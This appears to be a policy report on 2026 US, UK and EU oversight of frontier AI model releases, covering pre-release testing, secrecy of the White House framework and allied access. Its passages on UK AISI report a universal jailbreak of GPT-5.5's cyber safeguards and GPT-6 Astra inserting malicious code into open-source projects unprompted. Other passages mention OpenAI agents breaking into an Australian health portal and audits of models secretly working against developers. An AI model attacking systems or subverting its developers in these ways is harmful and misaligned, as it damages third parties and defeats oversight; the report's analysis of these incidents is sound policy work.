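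CNBC's report also described a newly launched programme called Gold Eagle. As retold by Quartz (2026), it would create a central government body whose agreement companies would need before bringing partners into a new model's rollout. That account of Gold Eagle's powers comes from one unnamed person. Quartz's article also calls for some caution because it describes Fable 5 as still restricted, although Anthropic had put it back on sale about three weeks earlier.

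Quartz calls Gold Eagle a clearinghouse, and it appears to be the one the order requested. If so, its reported role had grown beyond the order's clearinghouse provision, which covers flaws and patches but not access to models. The choice of partners falls under the separate framework, in which developers "collaborate" with the government.

A practical argument for joining the two jobs is that a body that knows which software has the worst unrepaired flaws is well placed to judge who most needs a model to find them. For example, it could notice that nobody had examined a program used by hundreds of small water companies, and give its maintainer early access. The drawback is that developers might decide whether to report flaws to the clearinghouse based on their hopes for the next release.

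### A framework that few have read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline, according to a White House official quoted in Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Even Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details by the morning of 4 August, the day the White House was due to brief them. The companies agreed to the framework at the meeting that day, according to Nolan (2026) in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*.

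The public did not get to read the White House's framework for evaluating AI models. *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions who said there was no plan to publish it. Forlini's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details.

What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings or heard about them. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) reports the following:

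- A covered frontier model is a closed model with state-of-the-art capabilities that presents national security risks. The framework does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk".
- Open models fall outside it, and nothing in it restricts an open model after release.
- During the 30 days, the models stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who uses them and limits on employees' access.
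- Officials from several offices share the review, and they want models as close to launch as possible.

The framework excludes open models, which leaves an obvious gap. This matters more for American companies that want to publish weights than for Chinese developers such as Moonshot and DeepSeek, which worry officials a good deal. A voluntary American review could hardly have covered the Chinese models anyway, because Moonshot, for example, has no reason to send its model to the NSA. Publishing weights is permanent, so powerful open-weight models are probably the ones that most deserve examination before release.

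The limits on employees' access are also unclear. Nolan reads them as applying to the developer's own staff, which would be a considerable restriction because engineers would lose a month's use of their best tool. Companies use unreleased models for their own work, and one of OpenAI's had been involved in the attack on Hugging Face that July. The limits may instead be aimed at government staff, since they would also fit the order's demand for protection against insiders while the government has a model.

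By September, The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* had described membership of the trusted-partner programme as perhaps one of the hottest tickets in corporate America, and reported widespread confusion about it. The order does not specify whether a bank that wants a place should apply to the developer or the White House, or what security it must have. The law firm A&O Shearman had already advised clients to approach the agencies early to improve their chances, according to Just Security.

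More than 25 organisations from the left and right wrote to the White House that month asking it to publish the framework. The letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), argues that unaccountable control over such an important technology would be inconsistent with democratic values and would probably reduce public trust. It adds that Congress needs to see the framework while considering its own laws. The group's press release calls the framework the only federal check on AI models before deployment. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

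### GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in stages from 3 September. According to its launch announcement, a limited set of organisations got the model first, and paying ChatGPT users and software developers were to follow in the next few days. OpenAI had said two days before the launch that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical level for cyber capability. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

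OpenAI's own safety rules are enough to explain why it held back the most dangerous part of Astra, so a staged release is not proof that officials asked for one. By contrast, OpenAI had judged GPT-5.6 ready for the public and delayed it at the government's request.

Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and initially restricted access to it, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026). Who chose Argon's first users is less clear than it was for GPT-5.6, where the request and the approximate number of partners became public within days.

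The best clue to the government's role in these releases comes from a dispute over British testers. A senior official told Politico that the administration wanted to test models and secure American systems before America's partners received the models. The official called this "our policy" for every new frontier model, according to *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic*, an article on the Greek news site Enikos. If officials applied the policy consistently, they tested both Astra and Argon before any foreign government did. But the director of UK AISI told a parliamentary committee that his institute had tested Astra before its release. OpenAI may have let the Americans test it first, or the administration may have applied the policy less strictly than the official suggested.

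Anthropic was more open about the government's role in the release of Mythos 5.1, saying publicly that it was coordinating wider access with officials.

### Too many agencies

Gold reported in June that the companies could not easily tell which part of the government was in charge. The White House had made the request to OpenAI, but the Commerce Department had imposed the ban on Anthropic. The order gave formal tasks to several agencies, and the most visible ones that summer did not always have the main formal role.

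| Body | Role under the order | Known actions from June to October |
|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | Advises on the framework through NIST | Banned foreign use of two Anthropic models; its secretary negotiated over GPT-5.6 |
| CAISI | None by name | Tested GPT-5.6 |
| Office of the National Cyber Director | Advises on the framework and on which models it covers | Asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, with the science office; hosted the August meeting |
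| NSA | Its director decides which models are covered | Its benchmark is classified |
| Treasury | Runs the clearinghouse and helps design the framework | Its secretary negotiated over GPT-5.6 |

Schwartz and Palazzolo of The Information reported that the cyber director's office hosted the August meeting. By then the office had become the companies' main point of contact, although the order gives the NSA the power to designate models.

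CAISI tests biological risks and safeguards as well as hacking, while the NSA knows more about foreign attackers and about flaws that nobody else has found. There is a good case for using both, but the order doesn't specify whose judgement should prevail if they disagree. For example, the NSA might consider a model's cyber skills too dangerous for a wide release, while CAISI finds that the safeguards reliably block them. The benchmark measures capabilities, but the danger to the public also depends on safeguards.

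A developer can also satisfy one agency and still be restricted by another. Completing the 30-day review does not protect it from an export control letter, because the order leaves Commerce's powers unchanged. Such a letter could cut off half the partners a developer had agreed with the cyber director only a week earlier. Lutnick's involvement in the GPT-5.6 talks made this less likely for OpenAI, but that safeguard relied on personal negotiation.

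Some agencies had opposite aims. CISA was supposed to help small hospitals get powerful models while the White House was asking OpenAI to limit one of them to 20 companies. The Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, but by early May the White House was working on guidance to let other agencies bypass the designation and use Anthropic's new models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that lawmakers described the administration's approach in August as "ad-hoc".

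A developer needs one office that can give a final answer. That office is justified in consulting all the relevant agencies first because, as defenders of shared responsibility can rightly point out, no single agency understands banking, intelligence, software and exports.

### The administration's case

The White House says it helps companies and does not supervise them. In a social media post quoted in King & Spalding's *White House issues executive order on AI innovation and security*, it denied overseeing AI models, saying such overreach would chill free speech and innovation. Its spokeswoman Liz Huston called the order a "common-sense approach" to balancing innovation and security, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*.

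The legal part of this case is sound, because a developer that releases a model without telling anyone does not violate the order. Fortune (2026) notes that OpenAI described its position as voluntary, unlike Anthropic's. OpenAI also got the broad release it wanted within the couple of weeks Altman had hoped for.

A developer has good reasons to take part willingly. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) describes models that can find unknown flaws, write working exploits and run complex operations with little human help. A company about to release such a model would want to know whether a foreign intelligence service was preparing to exploit it, and only the government can tell it that. The company might also prefer a few weeks of testing to being blamed for a public disaster. The government benefits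 because early access lets the Pentagon and federal agencies repair their systems before attackers get comparable help.

The delays so far have also been modest. A 13-day preview is much shorter than the 90 days in the May draft, and the critics' main examples are a staged launch and an 18-day ban. It would be odd to call this a licensing system in the ordinary sense, since a licensing authority can refuse permission permanently and punish those who go ahead without it.

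### The case that this is licensing

Critics from several political camps think the administration has created a licensing system without asking Congress. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Block Marks US Reversal, Warning to Silicon Valley* (2026) reported in June that the administration, after disclaiming a licensing regime, "has moved to do exactly that". Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Nolan that the result would be "far more arbitrary and burdensome" than President Biden's policy. The Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, reaches much the same conclusion.

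The comparison with licensing rests on what a company has to do in practice, which is much the same as what a licence applicant does. OpenAI changed its plans for GPT-5.6 at the government's request, let the government vet its customers, and waited for the go-ahead. Altman announced the preview as "bad news" and said it replaced the open launch OpenAI had been planning.

Anthropic's example makes refusal look dangerous. Suppose OpenAI expected a limited preview to cost it two weeks of general sales, and thought refusing might lead to an export ban. If each lost day cost the same and a ban would last 18 days, as Anthropic's did, complying would be cheaper only if the chance of a ban was above 78% (14 divided by 18). But when OpenAI agreed, Anthropic's models were still offline and nobody knew when they would return. If OpenAI expected a ban to last 60 days, the threshold would have been about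 23%. A ban would also have angered customers who had already built on the model, while a late launch would not. So a fairly small threat could make a reasonable company comply, even if no official voiced it.

This doesn't prove that OpenAI felt threatened, since it might have agreed out of patriotism or because it thought the testing was useful. But companies would behave the same way out of fear, so their willingness to take part is weak evidence for the administration's account that they feel free to refuse.

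Licensing under a statute would give companies some protections that an informal arrangement lacks. An agency would normally have to publish its criteria, decide within a deadline and give reasons that a court could review. Under the voluntary system, companies receive no formal refusal, so they have nothing obvious to appeal. Brad Carson, who runs a political group that campaigns for AI safety, accepts that the government may need to recall dangerous models, but told CNN that its approach was "ad hoc, personalized, opaque, possibly lawless".

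This creates a risk of favouritism. The Center for American Progress describes how officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out its Democratic counterpart. It says they could also hold back one company's model while allowing the release of a competitor's in which the president's family had invested, or demand changes to a model's political answers before allowing its release. The Center presents these as possibilities and offers no evidence that any has happened. They are still reasonable to guard against, because secrecy would make them very hard to detect.

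The president's allies were divided. David Sacks defended the ban on Anthropic in mid-June, but two weeks later he wrote that America would deviate from a pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). He was worried about losing the race with China, not about favouritism.

On the evidence up to October, the critics describe the position of the leading closed developers better than the White House does, because releasing a new flagship model without the government's agreement had become a serious business risk for those companies. "Licensing" is too strong a word for everyone else's position, since the framework doesn't cover open models and many companies with weaker systems will probably never have to deal with it.

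### Large companies and small ones

According to Just Security, the large developers may welcome a system based on negotiation because they can send executives to talk to cabinet secretaries, while a start-up may not know whom to call. Official partnership also gives them some of the state's authority and can help keep competitors out. One sign of this is OpenAI's plan to push for mandatory evaluations of advanced systems, although the company may simply believe they are needed.

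The August briefing lends the argument some support. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the briefing went to a selected group and that smaller and open-source companies were largely absent. A company outside the group can't tell how close its next model is to the threshold. It has to choose between volunteering for a process whose rules it hasn't seen and releasing a model that officials may later decide was covered.

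The framework could also help smaller developers catch up, because they avoid a month of government review and whatever limits come with it. But some developers of open models told Nolan that customers might prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. A hospital's lawyers would probably feel safer with a model that the NSA had examined, even if it had tested only the model's hacking abilities. It is too early to judge which effect is larger, because that depends on how buyers react, and the framework is secret and only three months old.

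Early access favours the companies on the list over others that use the models, as it did in April, when developers chose their own partners. Under the new arrangement, the government's judgement about threats should improve the choice of companies, but its political interests also affect the choice and may not improve it.

### What needs to be secret

The White House declined to comment when Axios asked about its plan to keep the framework private, but some reasons for secrecy are clear. If developers knew the benchmark's tasks, they could train a model to do badly on them and avoid designation, or their models might learn the answers by accident. Some tasks may use unrepaired flaws that the NSA knows about. A public list of trusted partners would also help thieves choose targets, and stealing an account from a small electricity company is probably easier than breaking into Anthropic.

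None of these reasons applies to the whole framework. Gold (2026), in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, reported for Semafor that the coalition asked for "the parameters of the process", a narrower request than publishing the tests. Officials could reveal what "state of the art" means, how long each stage may last, how a trusted partner qualifies and who hears complaints without disclosing any tasks or names. The Diffusion Rule of 2025, for example, publicly set out its computing threshold and security conditions.

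Representative Lori Trahan, who has co-sponsored a bill on frontier AI, told Nolan that oversight belongs in a civilian agency "where it can be seen and questioned". If the reviews moved to such an agency, the NSA could still run its secret tests and send the agency the results, and the agency could publish its decision. Officials would have to defend their general rules in public, including any that favoured the companies they had consulted.

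In mid-October the framework was still unpublished. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed several unknowns, including which models the framework covered and whether it prevented developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Conner was not a neutral source, since he also wrote the Center for American Progress's article, but allied officials trying to arrange their own tests had the same question about sharing.

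## Allied governments as testers and regulators, August to October 2026

Britain had tested American models before release since 2024, on terms it agreed with their developers. In September 2026 the White House reportedly asked two of those developers to let American testers go first. By then the European Union had legal powers over the same companies, but those powers did little to help Europeans when a developer kept a model out of Europe.

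### What UK AISI contributes

UK AISI has about 100 staff from British intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. They have found major safety gaps in every leading model they have tested, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The institute publishes its research and works with Britain's national security agencies.

UK AISI's work on GPT-5.5 in April shows the value and the limits of such tests. After six hours of expert effort, its testers found a universal jailbreak that got past OpenAI's cyber safeguards. OpenAI said it had dealt with the problem and that, in its own tests, the final version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) points out that UK AISI was unable to check the final version properly, so the public had only OpenAI's word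 that the fix worked. OpenAI also had no duty to act on what the institute found.

Testers can get access that customers can't. Before the launch of GPT-6 Astra, UK AISI tested it with OpenAI's cyber classifiers switched off. In 29.2% of simulated runs, the model attacked open-source projects by inserting malicious code, though nobody had asked it to (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations*). With the classifiers on, the testers might have seen mostly refusals and learned little about what the model could do for someone who stole it or jailbroke it.

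Ministers also use UK AISI's test results. Eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the UK government's *Open letter to businesses on AI cyber threats* (2026) cited the institute's tests to warn company bosses that criminals would soon need less skill to carry out cyberattacks. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* describes UK AISI as the only body outside the US that Anthropic allowed to assess the model's safety. Other governments had to rely on what the institute published, what Anthropic claimed or what the US government told them.

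### No legal right to a model

No British law requires a developer to submit a model for testing. When a member of Parliament asked in July 2025 whether the institute would get statutory powers, the minister Feryal Clark replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. The website Parallel Parliament republishes the exchange in *AI Security Institute* (2025). Her approach makes sense for a bank's lending software, which a financial regulator can inspect, but it works badly for a model's hacking skills because no regulator supervises the criminals who would use them.

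One argument for keeping the arrangement voluntary is that a company that cooperates willingly may lend its engineers and switch off its classifiers, while one compelled by law may do the minimum. Britain is also a fairly small market, so a developer that disliked a British testing law could launch there late or not at all. But the developer, or a government with more influence over it, can end a voluntary arrangement at any time.

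American testers also rely on agreements. CAISI signed new ones with Google, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026 and had renegotiated those with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). But CAISI belongs to the department that barred foreigners from two of Anthropic's models in June, so developers have a stronger reason to satisfy it.

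Parliament has trouble following this testing. In January 2026 a member asked which companies had given UK AISI their latest models before release. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, answered that the government does not give a running commentary on the models under test (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). Developers may insist on this discretion, but it makes it hard for outsiders to notice when the institute has not tested a model.

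The June export ban had already alarmed some British specialists. In July, Oxford researchers warned Parliament that the country could not rely on access to the most advanced AI (Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*). A minister had sounded more confident four days after the ban, telling the House of Lords that Britain was "not a bystander", since UK AISI had examined both Mythos and Fable before their release (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

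### The September dispute

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without letting UK AISI test it first. The Financial Times reported that this was the first time a developer had withheld a major model from the institute before launch, and that comparable American organisations got access (The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*). British officials feared that American AI companies were turning protectionist. Anthropic did not explain its decision.

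The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reports that, according to the letter, Anthropic had said no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1. De Zoete also said his staff had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint quotes his view that the institute could still test "a range of models that represent industry-wide capability jumps".

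De Zoete's point is partly right, since Astra gave the institute a good idea of what the strongest models could do that month. But each developer builds its own safeguards, so a test of OpenAI's model can't reveal a gap in Anthropic's.

Byrne (2026) complained in a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, that his committee had asked in July to meet the institute, waited almost two months for a reply, and then been offered a date when members would be away.

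On 24 September Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from UK AISI until the American government had tested them. According to Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. British officials played down the effect of the request and said the two countries were working closely on the issue.

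It is less clear which models the request covered. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* presents the request as the reason Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. That is plausible, because Anthropic said at the launch that it was coordinating wider access with the government. But the request became public more than three weeks after the launch, and none of the reports gives the date it was made. ITPro suggested that the request also covered Claude Opus 5.5 and two smaller GPT-6 models, all launched on 22 September, but neither company confirmed this.

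### Should American testers go first?

A senior American official gave Politico two reasons for the request. The government wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models, and the developers were American companies.

Security is a serious reason to limit who tests a model. A tester learns what the model can do, and may learn of software flaws that nobody has repaired. Every extra organisation with access gives spies another target. UK AISI shares its work with British security agencies and publishes some of its findings. A government that learns of a new danger to its power grid would want to start repairs before the news spreads.

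But American systems do not become secure in the few weeks that a test takes. In the earlier example of a single flaw, users needed 60 days just to install a finished patch. British testers would get each model months late if Washington waited until its systems were safe, and a delay lasting only until its own test finished would protect those systems very little.

Keeping models from British testers also does not reduce the larger risk of theft from developers. In *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, Butcher (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, told The Guardian that AI companies lack the security to stop a hostile country from stealing their models. A spy who can steal a model from its developer does not need to steal it from a testing institute. Developers can also host a model for testers without handing over the weights.

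The official's other reason, that these are American companies, explains why Washington has the authority to make such a request, but not why the request would make anybody safer.

The British government answered that the risks "do not stop at national borders". The day before Politico's report, Australian officials had disclosed that an OpenAI agent broke into a government health data portal in June and gained access to files (CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*). The breach shows that an American model can harm an ally whose government had no part in releasing it, though there is no evidence that a British test would have prevented the breach.

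Britain's better argument is that a second examiner finds some of what the first one misses. Suppose American and British testers each have a 70% chance of finding a particular gap in a model's safeguards. If their results are independent, both miss it 9% of the time (0.3 × 0.3), so at least one finds it 91% of the time. The real benefit is probably smaller, because the two institutes use similar methods and would tend to miss the same things, but there is still some benefit as long as the British find anything the Americans missed.

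This benefit depends on timing. Suppose the Americans use the full 30 days that Executive Order 14409 allows, and British testers need two weeks. If both start together, the developer has both sets of results by day 30. If the British start when the Americans finish, their results arrive on day 44. The developer must then delay for two weeks or let partners start using a model that only one government has tested. A company with a rival close behind will be tempted not to wait.

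Giving American testers a one-week head start would avoid most of this. British testers would finish on day 21, leaving nine days to repair what they found, and American officials would still learn of any urgent danger first. Overlapping tests also had a precedent, since the two institutes had tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet together in 2024. A week's priority therefore seems reasonable, but making the British wait for the whole American review would lose a useful check and add very little security.

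### Britain regains access

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the Trump administration had restored UK AISI's access to unreleased models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The newspaper credited Narayan's private lobbying. The next day Narayan said in a London speech that Britain had worked with the American government to keep the institute's access. He also credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together, according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

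Narayan said the institute was now evaluating the latest generation of models, and he named Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that he did not list the others. The institute's access to Argon is weak evidence that the White House had changed its mind, because the September request reportedly went to OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google. Google had also announced Argon, with restricted access, twelve days before the speech, so at least some of the British testing took place after the first users could have had it. It is unclear from the speech whether UK AISI ever received Mythos 5.1.

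Asked whether the access would last, Narayan said that anyone relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", though he was very confident about the latest generation. That degree of caution seems right, because the dispute ended only when officials in Washington agreed to end it, and Britain gained no legal right that would stop them from making the same request again. The restored access would face a harder test when Anthropic or OpenAI next considered a model too dangerous for the public.

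Narayan also planned to amend a cybersecurity bill then before Parliament to tighten the rules requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report security breaches involving AI. These reports would help Britain after an attack but would not give its testers access to a model beforehand.

He also said that two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities, and that officials were working to patch them faster. Britain was therefore using frontier models for defence as well as testing them, although he did not say which models the pilots used.

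### What the European Commission can demand

The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission legal powers that UK AISI lacks. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules for any general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 computational operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American Diffusion Rule. Developers of these models must test them, reduce serious risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents.

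Enforcement normally starts with a request for information. The Commission may first hold informal talks with the developer, which the Act calls a "structured dialogue". A formal request must state its purpose, the information required and the deadline. For example, the Commission might ask for a developer's results on cyberattacks and a description of its safeguards.

If the answers are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, the Commission can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the Act's scientific panel. It can demand access to the model for these evaluations through an API or other technical means, including source code.

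The Commission can then require the developer to comply with its duties. If an evaluation raises serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk, the Commission can also require measures to reduce that risk. Its strongest power is to restrict the model on the EU market or have it withdrawn or recalled. The developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding.

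A developer that refuses access, gives misleading answers or ignores an order risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

| | UK AISI | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Basis for access | Agreement with the developer | The AI Act |
| Usual time of access | Before release | Once the model is on the EU market |
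| If the developer refuses | No penalty | Fine |
| If the model is dangerous | Can warn the developer, ministers and the public | Can require repairs, restrict the model or have it withdrawn |
| If the developer withholds the model from the territory | Can test it if the developer agrees | Can negotiate, but has little to enforce |

Since August, the European Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine a developer that refuses. These powers would be valuable in a case like GPT-5.5, which OpenAI sold in Europe even though UK AISI could not properly check its final safeguards. But the Commission's check would probably come after customers had started using the model, whereas UK AISI found the GPT-5.5 jailbreak before the launch.

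The Commission had much less leverage over Mythos 5.1. The model was not on the EU market, so ordering its withdrawal would have changed nothing. ENISA got the older Mythos 5 by negotiating with Anthropic, not through the Commission's new powers.

The Commission may have an indirect route to Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model, as their predecessors were, and Fable 5.1 is on sale in Europe, the Commission could ask for access to Fable to investigate the risks of the shared model. It could argue that it needs a version without the classifiers to know what a jailbreak would release. Anthropic might object that the request was a way to gain access to a product it had never sold in Europe.

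The US government could also forbid Anthropic to comply. The company would then have to break American export law, pay European fines or withdraw Fable from the European market. Withdrawing might well cost Anthropic the least, and it would leave Europeans with less access than before. The Commission therefore has good reason to use this route carefully, if at all.

European law is strongest against a developer that wants European customers and has already put its model on sale. Britain's agreements can bring in testers earlier and cover a model that nobody in Britain is allowed to use, but they fail if the developer or Washington refuses. A country could combine the two approaches. Even with a testing law, it would want the developer's voluntary help before launch, and the developer might offer that help more readily if the law allowed tests afterwards.

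### Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore

Japan, Canada, Australia and Singapore each have an AI safety institute or an equivalent body. They rely mainly on cooperation too. All four joined the international network of such institutes that the United States launched in November 2024.

Japan's institute signed a cooperation agreement with Anthropic in October 2025, and Japan leads a G7 project on AI safety, according to CEPA. Australia's institute agreed with UK AISI in May 2026 to collaborate on best practice in evaluation and share research findings, AISI announced. Singapore has helped lead the network's joint tests. Canada's institute, which shares the abbreviation CAISI with the American one, also takes part in the network's work.

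An agreement between two institutes lets them compare methods, but it doesn't give either one access to a closed model. The network's first joint test, in 2024, used Llama 3.1 405B, whose weights the American company Meta had published, so the testers could run it without permission. Australia's institute would need Anthropic's consent, and probably the US government's, to examine a model like Mythos 5.1. UK AISI could share the findings from its own tests only if its terms with the developer allowed it.

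## Attempts to agree on shared rules, September to December 2026

Britain regained access to unreleased American models in October, but only by persuading officials in Washington. That autumn the Trump administration reached agreements with six AI companies and nine partner countries, and discussed a warning system with China. None of these arrangements gives an ally the right to use or test an American model.

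### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence", or SI, is the administration's new name for AI. An executive order issued the same day told federal agencies to use the term wherever the law allows, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

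Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) explains that the Accord fits on one page and has four layers of control. Each company agrees to monitor its models during training and after release for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and to stop the models from breaking into other systems. An internal team checks that these controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify.

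A company can ignore the Accord without breaking any law. Trump said it had moral force but that no court could enforce it, according to InfoCity's *Дональд Трамп и главы IT-гигантов США подписали соглашение о контроле над ИИ* (2026). According to the text, its measures may eventually have to become law. Business Standard points out that the Accord doesn't appoint a common auditor or prescribe a testing method.

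On 3 December officials met the signatories and announced dates for the first steps. According to CNA (2026), each company should have formed its internal team, hired its auditor and announced how it will introduce the controls by 31 December. The companies have committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and they "will aim" to have their board committees meet and review compliance by then.

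The dates let outsiders notice when a company is late, but the auditors will arrive a month before the minimum standards, so the first ones may have little to compare a company's controls with except the company's own description of them. The signatories stressed that they need audit standards and agreed to coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, according to Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026). The companies facing the audits will therefore probably write much of the standard.

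The best argument for the Accord is its speed. Six competitors accepted the same structure at once, when Congress had not yet agreed on a law. The Accord may also have some force without court enforcement, because directors who have received an auditor's written warning would find it hard to claim later that they didn't know about the problem.

But the Accord covers how a company checks its models, not who may use them or when they go on sale. Anthropic could comply fully while selling only to Americans. The administration's new Super Intelligence Force, which coordinates federal AI policy, could still consider who gets access. Its report on AI's risks and opportunities is due around 1 February 2027. Crowell & Moring's list of groups the Force will consult includes AI companies, infrastructure providers and religious organisations, but no foreign governments.

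### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In November OpenAI named four organisations that would examine its models from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the organisations get some of the resources OpenAI's own researchers use, such as source code, training data and copies of models saved partway through training. They can also question the staff responsible.

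Apollo Research will examine whether models, including some unreleased ones, could secretly work against their developers' intentions, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch them. METR will assess behaviour and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Goodfire will analyse models during training. Transluce will look for gaps in the tests OpenAI runs after training.

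This gives assessors deeper access than outside testers usually get. UK AISI found a jailbreak in GPT-5.5 but couldn't properly check OpenAI's fix. An assessor working inside the company could inspect the monitoring system and question the engineer who built it. OpenAI also promises public reports, which allied governments can read without needing permission.

OpenAI still chose the assessors and agreed on their tasks. It was also under pressure to act, and that week California sued the company, alleging 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". OpenAI tied the assessments to its promises under the Accord. The four tasks mostly concern whether a model behaves as its developers intend. A model that does so can still give an approved customer the means to attack a power grid, so the assessments would do little to help officials decide who should have access to the model.

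Anthropic signed the Accord too, and so has the same deadline of 31 December for hiring an auditor.

### The San Francisco Declaration

The United States and nine partners signed a declaration on 15 November under Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains behind AI. The partners were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and Japan were the only other G7 members to sign.

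The signatories agree that protecting sensitive technologies and critical infrastructure is essential to their economic security. According to VOA (2026), they promise to work together against thieves and smugglers of AI technology that could seriously endanger national security. The text printed in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) defines sensitive technologies broadly enough to include software and knowledge, so it probably covers model weights as well as chips. In it, the signatories also support cooperation on enforcing each country's own protective rules.

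In practice, Japan would help keep American technology away from thieves. The published text doesn't promise it anything in return. The closest it comes is a line in the preamble recognising the importance of "mutually beneficial access to emerging technologies". That line doesn't oblige anyone to provide access, so a Japanese minister could not use it to demand an American model for a hospital.

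The signatories also proposed five working groups, on innovation policy, AI adoption, supply chains, secure hubs for those supply chains, and AI security and resilience. An ally that wanted rules on access could raise them in the security and resilience group.

Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission did not sign on 15 November. Jacob Helberg, the American official behind Pax Silica, told the Financial Times that they would probably sign the following week, according to Anews. It is unclear whether they did.

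The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had already joined Pax Silica itself in June, along with Greece, according to XYZ.pl's *UE podpisała deklarację w sprawie przystąpienia do amerykańskiej inicjatywy Pax Silica*. The EU announced its membership on 25 June, when the Commerce Department still barred Europeans from both of Anthropic's new models, and joining did not exempt them.

Helberg argues that the G7 and G20 are poorly suited to this, and that "digital sovereignty" leads countries to spend money on inefficient duplicates of what already exists. The point about duplication is fair for data centres and chips, where a small country pays heavily to repeat what a neighbour does well. But a country that lost access to Mythos 5 overnight has some reason to pay for a duplicate. infoLibre's *La Unión Europea se une a la Pax Silica* (2026) calls the EU's membership of Pax Silica an advanced form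 of vassalage. That seems overstated, since the article also describes the founding declaration as non-binding, and a member can still buy from Mistral or build its own models.

### A warning channel with China

China's foreign ministry responded to the declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings" in AI. China was also negotiating with Washington. In September Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng discussed an emergency mechanism for the two countries to notify each other of serious AI incidents. VOA, citing Reuters, reported in mid-November that the mechanism was not yet operational and that the two sides still relied largely on direct contact between senior officials. Trump and Xi Jinping were due to meet in Shenzhen later that week, and Bessent expected the talks to cover how the two countries could warn each other and share ways of testing advanced models.

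The purpose is to stop an accident from turning into a security crisis. Suppose an American company's agents broke into a Chinese ministry's network, just as OpenAI's agents broke into an Australian government site. Chinese officials might mistake this for an attack by the US government and retaliate. A prompt message from Washington could make retaliation less likely, even if the officials did not fully believe it.

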